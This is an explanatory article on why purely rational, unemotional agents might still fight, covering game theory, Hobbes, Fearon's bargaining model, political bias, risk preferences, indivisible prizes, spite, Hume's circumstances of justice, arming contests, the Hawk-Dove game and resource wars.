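# Sources of conflict among purely rational agents: incentives, scarce resources and failures of cooperation

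## Rational agents, emotions and conflict defined

The study of conflict among rational agents belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and to the parts of political science and philosophy that draw on it. The basic question is whether two agents that felt no anger, fear or pride would ever fight each other. Many economists and political scientists hold that calm, calculating agents can end up in wars that leave all of them worse off. Everyday explanations of violence, which emphasize feelings, suggest that such agents would always negotiate a settlement. Which view is right depends a good deal on what "rational", "emotion" and "conflict" mean.

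### Rational agents

In economics and decision theory, a rational agent chooses whatever maximises its expected utility given its beliefs. Utility is a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. Expected utility is the average utility of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker values staying dry but carrying the umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. A second walker ranks the outcomes in the same order but minds getting wet less, and values them at 4, 2 and 8. For this walker, leaving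 the umbrella has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than the 4 from taking it, so the walker leaves it. Two agents who rank outcomes the same way can therefore rationally take different risks, including the risk of war.

A preference is a comparison between two outcomes, one of which the agent would rather have. Rationality requires preferences to be consistent. The same encyclopedia's *Preferences* (2006) describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A, trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the same stamp and 30 cents less.

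Rationality requires little beyond this kind of consistency. Preferences need not be selfish, so a parent who would sooner die than let a child die can be fully rational. Preferences need not be decent either. Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, points out that a person full of hatred acts rationally in the game theorist's sense so long as they consistently pursue what the hatred makes desirable. Beliefs may also be false. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, require only that an action be the best one available given the agent's beliefs, and they allow that a leader's payoffs may differ from what is good for the country. A ruler who starts a disastrous war for private gain, relying on bad intelligence, may therefore still be rational.

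### Emotions and preferences

Philosophers and psychologists have no agreed definition of emotion, according to the encyclopedia's *Emotion* (2018), though they broadly agree on what a typical episode contains. For example, a hiker who meets a grizzly bear judges it dangerous. Her heart races, she feels something unpleasant, her eyes widen, she can attend to nothing else and she wants to run. Theorists disagree about which of these parts makes the episode fear. Some pick the feeling, others the judgement of danger, and others the urge to flee.

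Leaving that dispute open does little harm to the study of conflict. Here, an emotion is broadly an episode that an agent undergoes in response to an event, with a feeling, a change in the body and usually an urge to act. A preference, by contrast, is a ranking that an agent can hold for years and act on calmly.

Cases such as revenge make emotions hard to separate from preferences. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Aristotle defined anger as a painful desire for revenge over a slight, which makes a preference part of the emotion. Some modern theorists go further and identify emotions with tendencies to act, which makes anger and fear look much like desires. A reasonable objection is that fear of a harmless dog is a mistake and ought to fade once the person learns that the dog is harmless, whereas a desire is not mistaken merely because the world fails to match it.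 Economic modellers have mostly ignored this difference. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on emotion describes their models as treating emotion as either a kind of belief or a kind of desire.

A farmer who burns down a rival's barn after a theft may be in a rage, or he may be carrying out a threat he made beforehand to deter theft. Jackson and Morelli count revenge as emotional when its only motive is anger at a past act, and as strategic when it is part of a plan to influence what others do. Their distinction leaves out the possibility that the farmer simply prefers that the thief suffer, and may have calmly waited years for a good opportunity to set the fire.

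Changing the circumstances can help tell these apart. If nobody will ever hear of the fire and the two men will never meet again, the deterrent farmer has no reason to strike. If a month goes by, the enraged farmer may cool down, while the patient one will not. These tests are rough, because people can stay angry for decades. But the question about unemotional agents has no content unless some wishes, including the patient farmer's, count as goals and not as emotions. Jackson and Morelli warn that an analyst can make any act look rational by declaring that the actor got a high payoff from it. An account of war among rational agents explains something only if the analyst has grounds for the payoffs other than the fighting itself.

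### Conflicts of interest and costly conflicts

"Conflict" also has two meanings. A conflict of interest exists whenever agents rank the possible outcomes differently. A buyer and a seller haggling over a used car have a conflict of interest because he wants a low price and she wants a high one, but the haggling usually ends in a sale.

A costly conflict is an outcome that is worse for every party than some other outcome they could have had. This definition follows Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* and can include wars that one side wins. Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, imagines two states disputing a territory worth $10 billion, where fighting would cost state A $2 billion and state B $1 billion. If A wins and takes all the territory, A gains $8 billion overall and B loses $1 billion. Both would have done better by splitting the land so that A got $9 billion of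 it and B got $1 billion.

Some fights fall outside the definition. If one side is purely spiteful and wants only for the other side to do as badly as possible, there may be no outcome that both prefer to fighting. Clifton thinks such extreme preferences are unlikely. Such fights are also less puzzling, because an agent that prefers fighting to every alternative has an obvious reason to fight.

The game of Chicken shows how game theorists apply these ideas. Two drivers race towards each other, and each must either swerve or dare the other by driving straight on. The first number in each cell is driver A's utility, and the second is driver B's. The numbers are illustrative.

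| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A dares** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The drivers have a conflict of interest, since each wants to dare while the other gives way. The crash at 0, 0 is a costly conflict, because both prefer any other cell.

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no available alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. Every cell except the crash is efficient. Moving from 3, 3 to 4, 1, for instance, makes A better off but B worse off. Efficiency does not measure fairness, so 4, 1 is as efficient as 3, 3.

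A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the game of chicken, if driver A drives straight and driver B swerves, A's payoff would fall from 4 to 3 by swerving and B's would fall from 1 to 0 by driving straight, so this is an equilibrium. The reverse, with B driving straight and A swerving, is also an equilibrium. Both drivers swerving is not, because either could raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by driving straight.

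An equilibrium need not be efficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives an example based on the ancient battle of Delium. Each soldier in the line reasons that if his side is going to win, his own contribution will hardly matter and he might be killed for nothing. If it is going to lose, staying is even more dangerous. Either way he does better to run. His comrades reason the same way, so they all run and the battle is lost before it begins, even though every one of them might be brave and might have preferred that they all stand and fight. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, since each of two players gains by betraying the other whatever the other does.

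Rational agents do not always reach an equilibrium. Clifton mentions a game of Chicken in which each driver thinks it likely enough that the other will swerve. With the numbers above, suppose that each puts the chance at 60 per cent. Daring then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and swerving has 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, so both dare and they crash. Neither driver needed to be angry or proud to do this, because daring was the best choice given their beliefs.

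### Hobbes's three causes of quarrel

The idea that people might fight because of their situation as well as their tempers is much older than game theory. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked how people would live without a government and found "three principal causes of quarrel": competition, diffidence and glory.

Competition arises when two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, and it makes them attack for gain. Diffidence, Hobbes's word for distrust, makes people attack for safety. He argued that a person who cannot be sure that others will keep the peace has no safer course than to overpower them first. Glory makes people attack for reputation, over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

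Of Hobbes's three causes of quarrel (competition, diffidence and glory), only glory looks like an emotion. Competition requires only two agents and a good they cannot share. Diffidence sounds like fear, but in *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, the sixth chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defined fear as aversion together with an opinion that the object will do harm. That is a preference plus a belief, and any rational agent has both. He defined glorying as a joy that arises from imagining one's own power. But he also observed that a man who punishes an insult extracts more respect from the offender and from bystanders, and an agent without pride could want that respect for the protection it brings.

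Scholars disagree about whether Hobbes himself held this view. Eggers reads *Leviathan* as deriving both competition and pre-emptive attack from people's circumstances, without assuming irrationality or a natural wish to dominate. But *Are Hobbesian States as Passionate as Hobbesian Individuals?* (2023) treats all three causes as mainly passions, while granting that attacking first is rational once everyone mistrusts everyone else. Hobbes did call his argument an inference "from the passions", but he counted every desire and aversion as a passion, even the desire for riches, so the phrase is weaker evidence for the second reading than it seems.

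Abizadeh (2011), in *Hobbes on the Causes of War*, goes further than the 2023 article. He argues that Hobbesian war comes primarily from prickly people who get angry at trivial slights, not from scarce resources or a ruthless drive to survive. He and Eggers weigh the passions in the text quite differently, but part of their disagreement is only apparent. Most wars could start from wounded pride even if competition and distrust would start some wars without it.

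### Whether emotion is necessary, and whether it matters

Arguments about emotion and war often confuse the question of whether conflict requires emotion with the question of whether emotion makes conflict more or less frequent. A factor can affect how often something happens without being necessary for it. Sober drivers crash, for example, but drunkenness still affects the number of crashes.

The two claims require different evidence. One coherent example of unemotional agents in a costly conflict, even an imaginary one, is enough to show that emotion is not necessary for such conflict. The claim about frequency requires comparing how often emotional and unemotional agents come into conflict when they face the same stakes, and reasoning about ideal agents cannot provide that comparison.

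Slantchev explicitly asks whether anger or error is necessary for war. He does not deny that people fight in anger or go to war by mistake. He reasons that if anyone could avoid so wasteful an activity, it would be agents who analyse their situation perfectly, so an explanation that works even for them has passed the hardest test. He remarks only in passing that anger and miscalculation can make war more likely, while fear may make it less likely. Jackson and Morelli add that a bargainer known to be quick to anger may get a better offer.

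A test of whether emotion is necessary for conflict must assume agents who are unemotional and know this about each other. Jackson and Morelli note that a perfectly rational leader may attack out of worry that the opponent is insane. Such an attacker feels nothing, but the war still depends on the possibility that someone is irrational. The agents should also dislike fighting itself, or the result is trivial.

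The two drivers in Chicken can meet all of these conditions and still crash. The example is rather weak, though, because the drivers have no chance to talk and each is wrong about what the other will do. States, firms and neighbours can usually negotiate before they fight, and when both sides would lose something by fighting, there is normally a range of peaceful deals that both would prefer.

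## Why a costly fight is puzzling between rational agents

If two sides know that they will both lose something by fighting, they know they would do better to agree in advance on roughly the outcome a fight would produce and avoid the losses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built a small model on this idea, and much of the later theory of war starts from it. He was challenging a common view among historians and political scientists that most wars are easy to explain because the leaders wanted them. On that view, a leader weighs the risks, judges the gamble worthwhile and attacks, and only accidental wars need a special explanation.

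Fearon objects that war is wasteful even when states want to fight. In Slantchev's example of a dispute over $10 billion of territory, the winner came out ahead, but both states would have done better by dividing the land. An explanation of war therefore has to show what kept the two sides from a deal they both would have preferred, not just why fighting looked attractive.

### The bargaining range

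Suppose that two states, A and B, dispute a territory. A's share can be anything from 0, where B has it all, to 1, where A does. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. Fighting has a cost of cA for A and cB for B, both greater than zero and measured in the same units as the territory. Each state cares only about its own share and costs, and is risk-neutral, which means that it values a gamble at its average result.

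A's expected utility from war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or p − cA, so A prefers any peaceful share larger than that. B's expected utility from war is 1 − p − cB. If A's share is x, B keeps 1 − x, so B prefers peace whenever x is smaller than p + cB. Both states therefore prefer peace at any x between p − cA and p + cB, which is called the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, so whenever fighting has a cost, there are peaceful divisions that both states prefer to war.

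Fearon illustrates the result with two people who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = $30 to each. Neither will accept less than $30, but any split that gives each person at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

Two people of unequal strength can still make a deal, but on different terms. If one has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the fight is worth $60 to the stronger and nothing to the weaker, so they can settle on any split that gives the stronger between $60 and $100. The range is still $40 wide, which is the sum of their costs. It narrows when fighting costs less. At a cost of $1 each, two evenly matched people can choose only splits that give each of them between $49 and $51.

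*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) draws a conclusion from models of this kind that sounds odd. A side that knows exactly how strong its opponent is, and how willing to fight, should always prefer to buy the opponent off, however much that takes. The smallest sufficient payment leaves the opponent as well off as war would, so the side that pays keeps everything saved by not fighting. In the case with the 80 per cent chance, the weaker person can hand over $60 and keep $40, whereas fighting would bring nothing.

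Ignorance of an opponent's aims does not explain every war. A few days before the Second World War began, the British Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the Prime Minister that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Britain had by then learned a good deal about Hitler's aims, and what it learned made war more likely. Powell concludes that something else must sometimes prevent a deal.

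### Anarchy and expected gain

Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose a costly fight over a deal. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist theorist of international relations, wrote that war occurs "because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon accepts that anarchy makes international politics different from life under a government, which can punish people who use force. But two people on a desert island with $100 between them can also fight without fear of arrest, and splitting the money would suit both of them better. An explanation based on anarchy has to show how the lack of an authority prevents such a deal. It may do so when one side would later break its promise and nobody could stop it, but that is a much more specific claim than Waltz's.

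Another explanation is that both sides expected to gain. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argued in the 1980s that war can be rational when each side's expected benefits from fighting exceed its expected costs. Both people in the $100 example meet this condition if they start with nothing, because each expects to come out of the fight $30 ahead. Fighting would still be foolish, because an even split puts each of them $50 ahead. War makes sense to both sides only if it beats every available bargain as well as the status quo.

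Two agents may fight because both expect to win. If each is certain of victory, each values the fight at 100 − 20 = $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. But their true chances of winning cannot add up to more than one, so at least one of them is wrong, and if they are rational they know it. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, Fearon holds that rational agents with the same information reach the same estimate. Disagreement between them therefore suggests private information, meaning that one side knows something about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, if neither had a reason to bluff.

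Explaining a war between rational agents who keep no secrets and break no promises requires dropping one of the model's assumptions about what the agents want, what they lose by fighting, or what they are fighting over.

### Leaders who gain while others pay

The model treats each state as a single agent that receives the gains from a war and bears the losses. A king who sends peasants to die for a province may receive the gains while bearing very few of the losses.

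Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, measure this mismatch with a ratio they call political bias, which is the leader's share of a war's gains divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains against losses as the whole country would. A general who takes 30 per cent of the plunder but owns 10 per cent of the country's wealth has a bias of 3. Bias can also fall below 1, for instance when a politician expects to lose office after a defeat.

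In one example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each country 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country expects to gain 0.5 × 40 = 20 and lose 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30, so an unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid fighting. A leader with a bias of 3 triples the expected gain to 60, so values the war at 60 − 30 = 30.

If this leader faces an unbiased one, a payment of 10 is just enough to keep the peace, because the biased leader also counts the payment three times. If both leaders have a bias of 3, each prefers war to peace and neither will pay the other anything. The countries then fight, although each can expect to end up 10 poorer. Bias can also explain why a weak country sometimes attacks a strong one, even though the war will probably leave the weak country worse off.

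Two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that prevents war, as long as the one who receives it can commit to peace. Jackson and Morelli offer this as a reason why democracies rarely fight each other, on the assumption that their leaders tend to be less biased. But citizens may also want a biased leader. In the example, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 from a neighbour with an unbiased leader. If the citizens choose such a leader before they know the stakes, however, they risk war. If the winner's prize turned out to be 60 instead of 40, the biased leader would want almost 17 to keep the peace, and the neighbour would still pay no more than 10.

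Political bias can lead calculating agents to war, since nobody in these examples needs to be angry or confused. But it leaves the question of why the citizens don't compensate their leader for keeping the peace. War makes the country as a whole poorer, so they could give him everything he hoped to gain from it and still be better off. In their survey of the reasons for wars, Jackson and Morelli suggest that the citizens and their leader may have no means of making such a contract. Fearon sets political bias aside, though he thinks it very important in practice.

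### A taste for gambling

A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between a certain $50 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. A risk-averse agent prefers the certain $50, and a risk-loving agent prefers the coin toss. Because war is a gamble, risk aversion widens the bargaining range, and two risk-averse sides would have reason to settle even if fighting wasted no resources. Two risk-loving sides may have no split that both prefer to fighting.

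Suppose each person in the $100 example values a share of x dollars at x²/100, so that the whole sum is worth 100 but half of it is worth only 25. If fighting still lowers each person's payoff by 20 on this scale, the fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each. A guaranteed share is worth 30 only when it reaches about $55, so no split of the $100 can give both people as much as they expect from fighting. If they had a milder taste for risk and valued half the money at 35, for example, both would prefer an even split to the fight.

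Fearon compares a leader this fond of risk to a compulsive gambler, who takes one bet after another until the state is gone. He doubts that many such leaders have existed, though he allows that Hitler may have been one. Powell's answer does not depend on how common they are. A war is a costly lottery, and anyone who likes the lottery should prefer it without the cost. The two gamblers could toss a coin for the $100. Each would value the toss at 50 and the fight at 30. So even if love of risk led them to reject every fixed division, both would still prefer the toss to fighting.

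The loser of the toss still has to accept the result, which is also the difficulty when the prize cannot be divided.

### Thrones and holy sites

Some disputes seem to allow only two results, as when two princes claim one throne. Suppose the $100 is a single banknote that nobody can exchange for smaller notes, so one person gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Neither amount lies between $30 and $70, so whoever would get nothing prefers to fight. Higher costs could still prevent the fight. If fighting cost each person $60, it would be worth −$10 to each, and either would rather give up the note.

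Fearon thinks that few disputes are like this. The side that gets the prize can usually pay the other or concede something on another issue. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, mention that Carthage avoided a war with Rome in 238 BC by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. If payment does not work, the sides can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars with each other by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

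The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon doubts that anyone considered letting the candidates reign in alternate years. Such an arrangement would have broken too many conventions to work domestically. If he is right, the throne was indivisible more because of domestic politics than because of the nature of a throne. Nationalism has similarly made land harder to divide, so modern leaders cannot trade it as freely as seventeenth-century rulers did.

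Disputes over holy sites look harder to resolve. Baliga and Sjöström cite the political scientist Ron Hassner, who argues that compromise is impossible in such disputes because each side will accept only complete victory. Offering money would do little to help if people would regard taking it as a betrayal.

Powell grants that the site is indivisible but argues that a bargain exists anyway. If A would win a war over the site with probability p, and fighting would destroy a fraction d of its value, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. A lottery for the site with the same odds is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, which is better for both. In the banknote example, a coin toss is worth $50 to each person and the fight only $30.

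After the toss, the loser has nothing and can still expect $30 from fighting, so the loser fights. Clifton makes the same point about two countries that draw lots for a holy site. Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves the parties to a contract dispute the expense of a trial, but only if the loser cannot then go to court anyway. He concludes that indivisible prizes give rise to a commitment problem and are not a separate cause of war. In a commitment problem, a deal that all prefer to fighting fails because someone would later gain by breaking it.

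This seems right for the banknote. It also suggests that a lottery could sometimes work without outside enforcement. If holding the prize made the winner so hard to attack that the loser's chance of victory fell below 20 per cent, the loser would expect a net loss from fighting and would do better to accept the result.

Powell's argument is less convincing when people object to the lottery itself. Believers may think it sacrilege to settle the fate of a shrine by tossing a coin, and Baliga and Sjöström note that pride and ideology can rule out both the toss and a compromise. Such people can be perfectly rational and still may not accept a lottery with the same odds as a war, however little damage it does. Jackson and Morelli mention a more extreme case in their survey, a ruler whose goal is to eradicate another religion. There may be no agreement that would satisfy him, even if both sides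 could be sure it would be enforced.

### Spite and purely relative goals

That ruler's goal concerns what happens to other people, whereas the agents in Fearon's model care only about their own share and costs. Bargaining depends to some degree on each side caring about its own outcome. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling observes that one side can coerce another only if their interests are not absolutely opposed. If each enjoyed the other's pain above all else, they would just go on hurting each other.

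Suppose the two people with $100 care only about the gap between them, so each values a result at their own money minus the other's. An even split is now worth 50 − 50 = 0 to each. If they fight, the winner ends up with 100 − 20 = $80 and the loser with −$20. Each has an even chance of being $100 ahead or $100 behind, so the fight is also worth 0. The costs cancel because each person loses the same $20.

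No split leaves both A and B better off than fighting would. If A gets $60 and B gets $40, A finishes $20 ahead, which is worth 20 to A and −20 to B, so B would rather fight. If either gets more than $50, the other prefers to fight, and at exactly $50 each, both are indifferent. Unequal costs only change the split at which both are indifferent. If fighting costs A $10 and B $30, A can expect to finish $20 ahead by fighting, so the only split both will accept is $60 for A and $40 for B.

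These agents are indifferent between an even split and an evenly matched war, however destructive, provided that the war hurts both equally. They might therefore choose either. Their fight would not count as a costly conflict, because no available outcome is better for both of them. They also need not feel envy, since a state can have the relative goal of wanting land only to outmatch its neighbour and may still bear that neighbour no ill will.

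The range closes in this way only if both sides have purely relative goals. If A cares about the gap and B just wants money, A insists on more than $50, B will settle for anything above $30, and they can agree on any share for A between $50 and $70.

Spite lies between ordinary self-interest and complete opposition. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if it is intrinsically motivated, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. This includes vengeful agents, who value harming those they think have wronged them, and agents who value harming a particular group. Spite can make fighting seem less bad, because damage to the opponent partly offsets the agent's own losses. It can also make winning more rewarding, because the opponent ends up with less.

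Suppose that in Fearon's example each person values their own money minus a fraction of the other's. If the fraction is one half, the $20 cost of fighting feels like $10, and the difference between winning and losing grows from 100 to 150. The bargaining range shrinks as the fraction rises.

| Fraction of the other's money that each subtracts | Smallest share each will accept | Width of the bargaining range |
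|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30.00 | $40.00 |
| 0.2 | $36.67 | $26.67 |
| 0.5 | $43.33 | $13.33 |
| 1 | $50.00 | $0.00 |

With a fraction of 1, the two care only about the gap between their payoffs. Pure spite on one side is also enough to rule out any settlement that both would accept. If A is spiteful, A will settle only if B gets less than the $30 B could expect from fighting, so B will refuse.

A third party can restore room for a deal between A and B. Suppose each compares its own money with the average held by two rivals, the other fighter and a bystander. Anything A and B destroy by fighting then leaves them both worse off relative to the bystander. Each subtracts only half of the other's money, so they have the $13.33 of room shown in the third row.

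Clifton groups spite and love of risk as conflict-prone preferences, which shrink the bargaining range. He also includes unforgivingness, the wish to punish an opponent indefinitely if one does not get one's preferred settlement. Two unforgiving agents who prefer different settlements have no deal that both would accept. Milder versions of these preferences leave a deal available but make other mistakes more likely to start a fight. Someone who does not know how little the other person would accept might demand $60 of the $100. Without spite, the other person accepts the remaining $40. If each person values a split as their own money minus half of the other's, the same demand starts a fight, because neither will accept less than $43.33.

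## What scarcity of resources contributes

Halving the money in Fearon's example leaves the bargaining range as wide as before. If two evenly matched people have $50 to divide instead of $100, and a fight still costs each of them $20, fighting is worth $5 to each, and the range is still $40 wide.

Scarcity gives agents something to fight about. Land, money and fuel serve almost any goal, so agents with different aims can want the same supply. Jackson and Morelli hold that a war between rational actors needs both a prospect of gain for at least one side and an obstacle to a deal. Scarcity can clearly contribute to the prospect of gain, but its connection to the obstacle is less obvious.

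### Hume's circumstances of justice

In *Of Justice* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that scarcity explains why people have rules of property. He imagines a world where nature supplies everything anyone could want. Nobody there would bother with property, because a person whose goods were taken could pick up something just as good. People who cared about their neighbours as much as themselves would not need property either, and Hume thinks that families come close to this. But the rules lapse when people are in desperate need. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever will save them, regardless of who owned it, and Hume doubts that this is a crime.

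Ordinary life is "a medium amidst all these extremes". Goods are limited, but work can produce more of them. People favour themselves and their friends, but they can learn the advantage of fair rules. Philosophers now call this combination of moderate scarcity and limited generosity the circumstances of justice.

The goods must also be worth taking. In a passage from his earlier *Treatise*, reprinted in *Justice and Property*, Hume points out that someone who deprives us of our bodily advantages gains nothing by it. But possessions keep their full value when they change hands, and there are too few of them to satisfy everyone.

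On Hume's account, people have reason to make rules when resources are moderately scarce and to break them when scarcity is extreme, even if no one is angry. Hume does not calculate how much rivals would spend on taking and guarding goods if they had no rules, but economists have since done so.

### Arming over a prize

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth $100, and each can spend money on weapons to get it. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) describes a model in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If A spends a and B spends b, A's expected payoff is 100 × a/(a + b) − a.

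One more dollar raises A's chance of winning by about b/(a + b)². A therefore keeps spending until 100 × b/(a + b)² falls to 1, when the last dollar adds only a dollar to A's expected winnings. B does the same. Because the rivals are identical, they spend equal amounts, so b = a and the condition becomes 100/(4a) = 1, which gives a = 25. Together they spend half the prize on arms before any fighting begins. Each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 25 = $25, whereas two unarmed people who shared the prize would have $50 each.

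Neither A nor B gains by cutting spending alone. If A spends $20 against B's $25, A's chance of winning drops to 44 per cent and A's expected payoff to about $24.40. If both spent nothing, either could take the whole prize by spending a dollar. The waste grows with the number of rivals. By the same calculation, ten rivals would each spend $9, or $90 in all.

This conflict leaves both sides worse off than if neither had armed. It is a better example than the crash in Chicken because A and B each correctly predict what the other will do. They lack a way to enforce an agreement not to arm.

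The result depends on how weapons affect the chance of winning. Economist Jack Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares this model with one in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio. In the difference model, an unarmed side has some chance against an armed one. If the first dollar of weapons raised the chance of winning the $100 by less than one percentage point, and later dollars added even less, two unarmed rivals would have no reason to start arming.

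Rivals also arm less when the prize is smaller, which counts against the idea that shortages cause fights. If the prize falls from $100 to $40, each side spends $10 on arms instead of $25. In this model, a shortage makes rivals arm more only if it makes what is left more valuable to them.

Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas also studied rivals who have to produce what they fight over. Each side divides its resources between producing goods and arming, and the winner takes everything both have produced. If each starts with 100 units of resources and the two are equally productive, each puts 50 into arms. Together they produce 100 units of goods instead of 200, and each can expect to get 50 on average.

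Suppose A starts with 120 units and B with 80. Each still puts 50 into arms, so A produces 70 and B produces 30, and each has an even chance of taking all 100. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. He argued that the poorer side gains relatively more from arming than from producing. The paradox can fail under other assumptions. For instance, if the two sides' inputs complement each other in production, the side with more resources is more likely to win.

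Being better at producing goods is a disadvantage in this contest. If A gets four units of goods from each unit of resources and B gets only one, A gives up four times as many goods as B for each weapon. B then arms twice as heavily as A and wins two times out of three. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why, for much of history, kings and knights lived better than the people whose work fed them.

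A peaceful settlement does not necessarily reduce arming. If the two sides agree to divide the goods in proportion to their chances of winning, each arms as much as it would for a war, because more weapons bring a larger share. The settlement preserves what fighting would have destroyed, which may be a great deal, but the resources spent on weapons are still lost.

### Hawks and doves

Animals also fight over food and territory, and they cannot make binding agreements. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price applied game theory to such fights in 1973, and their work led to a simple model called the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals meet over a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injury lowers its payoff by C. A dove displays strength but retreats if the other attacks. When two doves meet, each gets the prize half the time. When two hawks meet, each is equally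 likely to win or be injured. The table gives the average payoff to the animal on the left.

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

If a fraction p of the population are hawks, a hawk's average payoff is p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V and a dove's is (1 − p)V/2. The better strategy leaves more offspring and spreads until the two do equally well, which happens when p = V/C. If the prize (V) adds 40 to an animal's payoff and an injury (C) subtracts 100, then 40 per cent of the animals are hawks and 16 per cent of meetings end in a fight. If V is greater than C, a hawk does better than a dove against either opponent, so the whole population becomes hawks.

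Hunger can raise V, because a meal matters more to a starving animal than to a well-fed one. If V doubles from 40 to 80, hawks make up 80 per cent of the population and fights break out in 64 per cent of meetings. The average payoff falls from 12 to 8, even though each meal is worth twice as much. At V = 120 every animal is a hawk and averages 10, while a population of doves would average 60. The strategies could be fixed, inherited habits, so these results don't require the animals to feel anything.

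Maynard Smith later added a strategy he called "bourgeois". A bourgeois animal fights like a hawk for what it holds and retreats like a dove from what another animal holds. If all the animals do this, they never fight, and they have something like property without any law. With V at 40 and C at 100, each averages 20 if it is the holder half the time, and a hawk that joined them would average only 5. At V = 120, though, the hawk would average 65 and the others 60, so the convention would break down. Hume's shipwreck has much the same structure, because a man who will drown without the plank has little to lose by fighting its owner for it.

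Unlike the animals in this game, people can make each other offers, but Baliga and Sjöström show that bargaining can itself become a Hawk-Dove game. One side may occupy part of a disputed territory and make it hard for itself to withdraw, hoping that the other will give way. If both do so, the result may be war. In the 1750s the French and British governments sent expeditions and built forts in the Ohio River Valley to stake their claims. The historian Patrice Higonnet, whom Baliga and Sjöström cite, argues that neither government wanted to fight, but local forces clashed and neither side found a way to back down.

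### When a resource runs down

Both the contest and the Hawk-Dove game predict more conflict when a shortage raises the value of what is at stake. *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2011) works out when this happens for a resource that runs out, such as oil. In their model, one country owns the resource and sells it to another. The buyer can instead arm and invade at any time, capturing part of the remaining stock and destroying the rest.

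The result depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. An elasticity below 1 means that purchases fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. The table starts with 100 units sold at $1 each and shows how the buyers' total bill changes as less is sold.

| Units sold | Bill if elasticity is 0.5 | Bill if elasticity is 2 |
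|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $100 |
| 50 | $200 | $71 |
| 25 | $400 | $50 |

A successful invader no longer pays this bill. When the elasticity is below 1, the saving grows without limit as the stock runs down, so it must eventually exceed the fixed cost of an army that can capture the whole stock. Invasion may still not be worthwhile if it would destroy much of the stock. When the elasticity is above 1, the saving shrinks, so a buyer that prefers peace now will continue to prefer it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite estimates of the elasticity for oil that range from 0.01 to 0.1 in the short run and are higher, but still below 1, in the long run.

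Competing firms in the selling country can bring the war forward. If they expect an invasion in ten years, they will sell everything before then, because whatever is still in the ground will be lost. Selling faster makes the resource scarce sooner, which gives the buyer a reason to invade sooner, so the firms sell faster still. In the simplest version of the model, where nothing limits the speed of extraction, any war occurs at the start. This happens even if the war would ruin the selling country, because no single firm can prevent it by selling more slowly.

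The seller's government can sometimes keep the peace by taking control of sales, slowing extraction and offering the buyer good terms. But its control can also cause a war that would not have happened under free competition. The government cannot commit to good terms in the future, so the buyer has to stay armed to get them, and the seller in effect pays for the weapons. If this would cost the seller more than a war, war breaks out. Scarcity makes invasion more tempting in this model, but the two countries miss a better deal because neither can commit to it.

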